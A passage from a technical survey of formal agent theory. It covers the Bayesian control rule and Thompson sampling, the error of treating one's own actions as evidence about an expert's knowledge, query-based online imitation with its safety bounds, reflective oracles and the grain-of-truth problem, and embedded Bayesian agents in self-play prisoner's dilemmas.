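Ortega and Braun (2008) turned this correction into a general method in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. A designer has a list of possible environments and an agent suited to each, but doesn't know which environment the learner will face. Ortega and Braun call each pair an operation mode, which consists of a hypothesis about what the learner will observe and a policy for what to do.

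They looked for the learner whose behaviour differs least, on average, from that of the agent suited to the actual environment. They measured the difference by relative entropy, the expected number of extra bits it takes to record events when using the wrong probabilities. If the learner's past actions count as ordinary data, the solution is the learner that deceives itself. If they count as interventions, the only solution is what Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule. With w(m) for the weight of mode m, it is:

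probability of action a = Σ w(m) · P(a | m, history)

new w(m) ∝ w(m) · P(observation | m, history, action taken)

To follow the first line, the learner can draw one mode at random according to the weights and act on that mode's policy. This method is called Thompson sampling. The second line changes the weights only in response to observations. Suppose the learner goes left, where the probability of a reward is 0.8 under the first mode and 0.4 under the second. If both modes start with weight 0.5, the first mode's weight becomes 2/3 after a reward and 1/4 after no reward.

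Ortega and Braun tested the rule on slot machines with ten levers, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. The rule earned less at first than Gittins indices, a method that calculates in advance how much exploring is worthwhile, but eventually performed about as well. Computing the indices took several hours. A learner that usually pulled the best-looking lever and occasionally tried others got stuck, pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time.

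Ortega and Braun proved that, if a finite list of modes includes the true one, the learner's action probabilities converge to those of the true mode's policy under two conditions. One condition, boundedness, requires that the evidence for the true mode over any other stay within a fixed distance of its expected value with high probability, whichever policies the learner has been using. They compare this to ergodicity, which roughly means that early accidents don't change the long-run pattern.

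They call their assumptions mild, but boundedness is strict as stated. When rewards are random, the gap between the evidence and its expected value typically grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bound. Many ordinary slot machines therefore fail the condition. The rule can still converge on them, because the condition is only sufficient, but the theorem doesn't explain why it succeeds.

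The other condition is consistency. If a mode makes the same predictions as the true mode for as long as the learner follows the true mode's policy, the two modes' policies must also converge. Suppose there are three buttons, and two modes both predict a reward of 0.5 for the left one and 0.3 for the middle one, but their predictions differ for the right one. If one mode's policy is always to press left and the other's is always to press middle, the learner never presses right and never finds out which mode is correct. If it gives the modes equal weight, it presses middle half the time forever and gets an average reward of 0.4 a round. Consistency rules this out, since a designer who prefers higher rewards would have both policies press left.

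Even when the rule converges, the learner only ends up behaving like the agent the designer made for that environment. It earns a good payoff if that agent does. Mistakes made while learning can still lower its payoff. For example, against a grim-trigger opponent, a learner that tries a mode whose policy is to defect loses the opponent's cooperation for good.

### Imitating an expert who knew more

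The same error can occur when a learner builds its model from recordings of an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly predicts a prize whichever box the expert opens.

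The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks at random, because it predicts that the expert is equally likely to pick either box. If it treats its choice as another recorded action, it assigns probability one to the prize being in that box, although the chance is only one half. The prize's location determined the expert's choice but not the model's. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the inference from the choice to the prize's location, and the predicted chance of a prize returns to one half.

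This correction requires knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the model would be right to predict a prize. The recordings of actions and prizes would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which correction to make.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an expert at a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which lever is best.

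Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. But if the imitator counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The combined factor is 2, so each losing pull doubles the odds on lever 3.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The imitator that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on the best lever in one run and mostly repeated a bad one in the other two. The imitator that treated its own pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

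A language model can make the same mistake with its own sentences. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers have usually seen the menu. If a model guesses "cheeseburgers" and then reads its own sentence as if such a person had written it, it will treat its guess as evidence about the menu. The problem largely disappears when the observations already reveal whatever the expert knew. For example, a player who can see the prize through the side of the box won't draw a false conclusion from its own choice.

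Ortega and colleagues show how to train a learner to avoid the error when an expert is available. The learner predicts the expert's action and then acts. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the learner for giving that action a low probability. The learner's own actions become part of the history, so it learns what an expert would do after actions the expert didn't choose.

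Recordings alone can't provide this training. If the learner's move differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the learner's move may come from a task with different hidden facts. More recordings don't solve this problem, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues left it open.

### Asking when the candidates disagree

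An imitator can use a more cautious method if the demonstrator is available during the task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that either acts or asks the demonstrator to act instead. It has a list of policies the demonstrator might be following and updates their probabilities only on the demonstrator's moves, so it can't be misled by its own. It also doesn't need a model of the environment.

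Before each move, the imitator ranks the policies from most to least probable. It considers a policy if that policy's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of the considered policies assigns to that action. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

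The first candidate goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the lowest probability is 0.1 for left and 0.1 for right. The imitator therefore asks 80% of the time. If the demonstrator's first three moves are all to the left, the second candidate's probability falls to 1/730. If α is 0.01, this is below the threshold, so the imitator drops that candidate, goes left with probability 0.9, and stops asking.

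If the second candidate was the demonstrator, the chance of seeing three such moves was one in a thousand. After that unlucky start, the imitator copies the wrong policy forever, because it no longer asks the questions that would reveal the mistake. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of ever dropping the true policy is at most α/w, where w is the probability the imitator gave that policy at the start. Here the bound is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. A smaller α reduces this risk but makes the imitator ask more often.

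The other results require the demonstrator's policy to be on the list. Let θₜ be the chance of asking in round t. With k available actions,

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ k · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum covers infinitely many rounds and is finite, so the chance of asking must shrink to zero. If the imitator never drops the true policy, its action probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's.

Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a learner driver got a new car after every crash. These results don't need that assumption, so they also apply when a single early mistake can affect everything that follows, such as when a sales representative offends a client and can't start over with them.

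For such cases, Cohen and colleagues also bound the chance that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator would rarely cause. The bound approaches zero as the demonstrator's chance of causing the event does, but it is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's chance is smaller than about one in 10^21,000.

The imitator did much better in a simulation than these bounds suggest. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, imitating a human agent who could have been following any of about half a million policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the policies are equally likely at the start, the bound on the sum of θₜ³ is about 2 × 10^50, though the sum over a single run can't exceed 32,768.

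The bound on rare events also assumes fairness, which here means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds to *who* chose an action. Cohen and colleagues remark that if an action's effects depend on who took it, it is unclear what imitation achieves.

Within these limits, the imitator's behaviour comes to resemble the demonstrator's. The theorems don't guarantee that this behaviour is profitable, and an imitator of a bad investor will learn to invest badly.

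### When the chooser must be among the candidates

Both the Bayesian control rule and Cohen and colleagues' imitator require the true hypothesis to be on their list of candidates. This is harder to ensure when the environment contains other learners whose policies depend on what they expect the chooser to do, because the list may then have to include policies as sophisticated as the chooser's own.

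An agent's list of policies contains a "grain of truth" if the agent gives positive probability to the policies the other agents actually follow. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round t, the list contains a policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The list also contains the policy that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. That response is on the list, so two players who each choose the best response can both be right to consider only the policies on it.

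Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property, because the best response to the longer list is no longer on it. An agent that finds the best response to every policy on a list usually has to be more powerful than any of them. If that agent is then added to the list, the best response to the new list may need to be more powerful still.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Each question is whether a program T outputs 1 on an input x with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

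An oracle can avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle indicates is less likely. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and either answer is allowed. Similarly, when a sentence compares its own price to a threshold, a logical inductor keeps the price close to that threshold.

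Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy. The class also contains the best responses to any prior over it, provided a program can approximate that prior from below. The oracle isn't computable, but one exists whose answers a program can approximate more and more closely, with no way to compute how close the approximation is at any point.

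Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth make accurate predictions but don't necessarily get good payoffs. An earlier theorem about repeated games shows that if they know how their environment works and each chooses the best response to its beliefs, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may cooperate forever or, after some point, defect forever.

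An agent that doesn't know how its environment works may never learn to act well if it always follows its best estimate. It may avoid an action because it believes the action could do permanent harm, and so never discover that the action is safe. Leike and colleagues report that agents using Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this problem, and that they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable environment with several agents. But an agent that explores may do harm it can't undo, and the equilibrium may still be poor for everyone.

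### Predicting one's own actions as part of the world

Leike and colleagues' agents predict other agents but treat their own actions as free choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does not treat an agent's own actions separately. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behavior as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, and its actions can be evidence about other agents.

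Mistaking one's own actions for evidence seems to be the error that the Bayesian control rule was designed to prevent. Ortega and Braun hold that reasoning from one's own actions leads to paradoxes, and they cite Nozick's article on Newcomb's problem. But if the same program controls two players, one player's actions can be real evidence about what the other will do.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In the first of two equally likely universes, the shared program cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. Each copy uses its own random numbers. If the agent counts its own cooperation as evidence, its belief in the first universe rises to 0.9, and it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the figure is 0.18. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the results are:

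| | Own move is evidence | Own move is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of cooperating | 2.46 | 1.50 |
| Expected payoff of defecting | 1.72 | 3.00 |

The calculation that misled the first learner now favours cooperation, and it can be sound. In the earlier example, the candidates were policies to copy, and the learner's own coin toss decided which one it followed. Here each universe describes the program that produces the agent's move, so if one of the descriptions is correct, the move carries information about the copy.

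The agent must be right about this, however. If it picks its move by comparing the two payoffs in the first column, it always cooperates, and neither universe describes an agent that does so. A correct universe would have to include this comparison and its result. (ADT can refer to its own source code, but a name for itself doesn't provide a correct prediction of what it will do.)

Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume that the agent gives positive probability to the true universe, including itself. They prove that such agents converge to what they call an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. Their theorem does not cover convergence to what they call an embedded equilibrium, in which the policies are best responses given the agents' actual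 similarities.

The difference affects payoffs. A grain of truth makes the agent's predictions about what happens accurate, but its beliefs about actions it rarely or never takes can remain wrong. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that believes taking 10 would yield nothing is responding optimally to its beliefs when it always takes 5. Copies that reason from their own actions can earn 3 points each in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the best available outcome.

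To show that the assumption can be met, Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that consider every computable universe and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The agents use reflective oracles to include themselves in these universes. A universe with two similar agents usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can describe both agents. Agents with this prior therefore expect some similarity between themselves and others from the start. Like Leike and colleagues' agents, they are idealised and can't run on a real computer.

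### Copying what the world would have done

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) also starts from a prior over programs that generate both actions and observations, with more weight on shorter programs. But its agent goes back to treating its own actions as interventions, so it updates only on the observations it receives in response. It chooses actions by sampling from its prediction of what should come next.

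The agent aims for what Ortega calls the counterfactual action, the one the world would have produced if it had continued in the agent's place. Suppose the world writes a list of questions and answers but leaves out some of the answers. A coin toss decides whether the world or the agent fills each gap. The agent sees the answers the world fills in and can learn from them, and when it has to fill a gap itself, the right answer is the one the world would have given.

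The agent must not be able to tell beforehand who will fill the gap. Otherwise, a program could fit all the visible answers but give different ones whenever it was the agent's turn, and no evidence would count against that program. The coin toss must also be independent of the answer. If the world filled only the easy gaps, the agent would learn little about the hard ones.

Under these conditions, Ortega bounds the total difference between the agent's action probabilities and the correct ones, measured by relative entropy. Let w be the prior weight of the program that generates the world, and suppose the odds that the agent rather than the world has to fill a gap never exceed r. Then

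expected total difference ≤ r · ln(1/w)

The agent's overall prediction always gives the true program's prediction a weight of at least w, so its accumulated error on everything the world writes can't exceed ln(1/w). Because the coin toss gives a fair sample of gaps, the error on the agent's gaps is at most r times as large.

For example, suppose the true program has a weight of 2^(−100) and the coin is fair, so r is 1. If each gap has one correct answer, the agent can expect at most about 69 mistakes in total, however long the list. If the agent has to fill 90% of the gaps, r is 9 and the limit is about 624. But the program must generate everything the world writes, not just the answers. If that takes a million bits, the limit with a fair coin is about 693,000.

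Ortega also shows that suitable examples can teach the agent any computable rule, including different rules for different kinds of question. One such rule could be to choose the plan with the highest reward. The agent would then maximise reward because the examples showed it how, but if they showed bad plans, it would learn those equally well. Ortega states that his results don't guarantee optimal rewards or safety.

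The agent isn't computable either. Ortega notes that every computable way of predicting or acting fails in some computable environment designed to defeat it, much as the argmax agent fails on the evil problem. A computable learner can succeed on all programs up to some length, but its own description must grow in proportion to that length.
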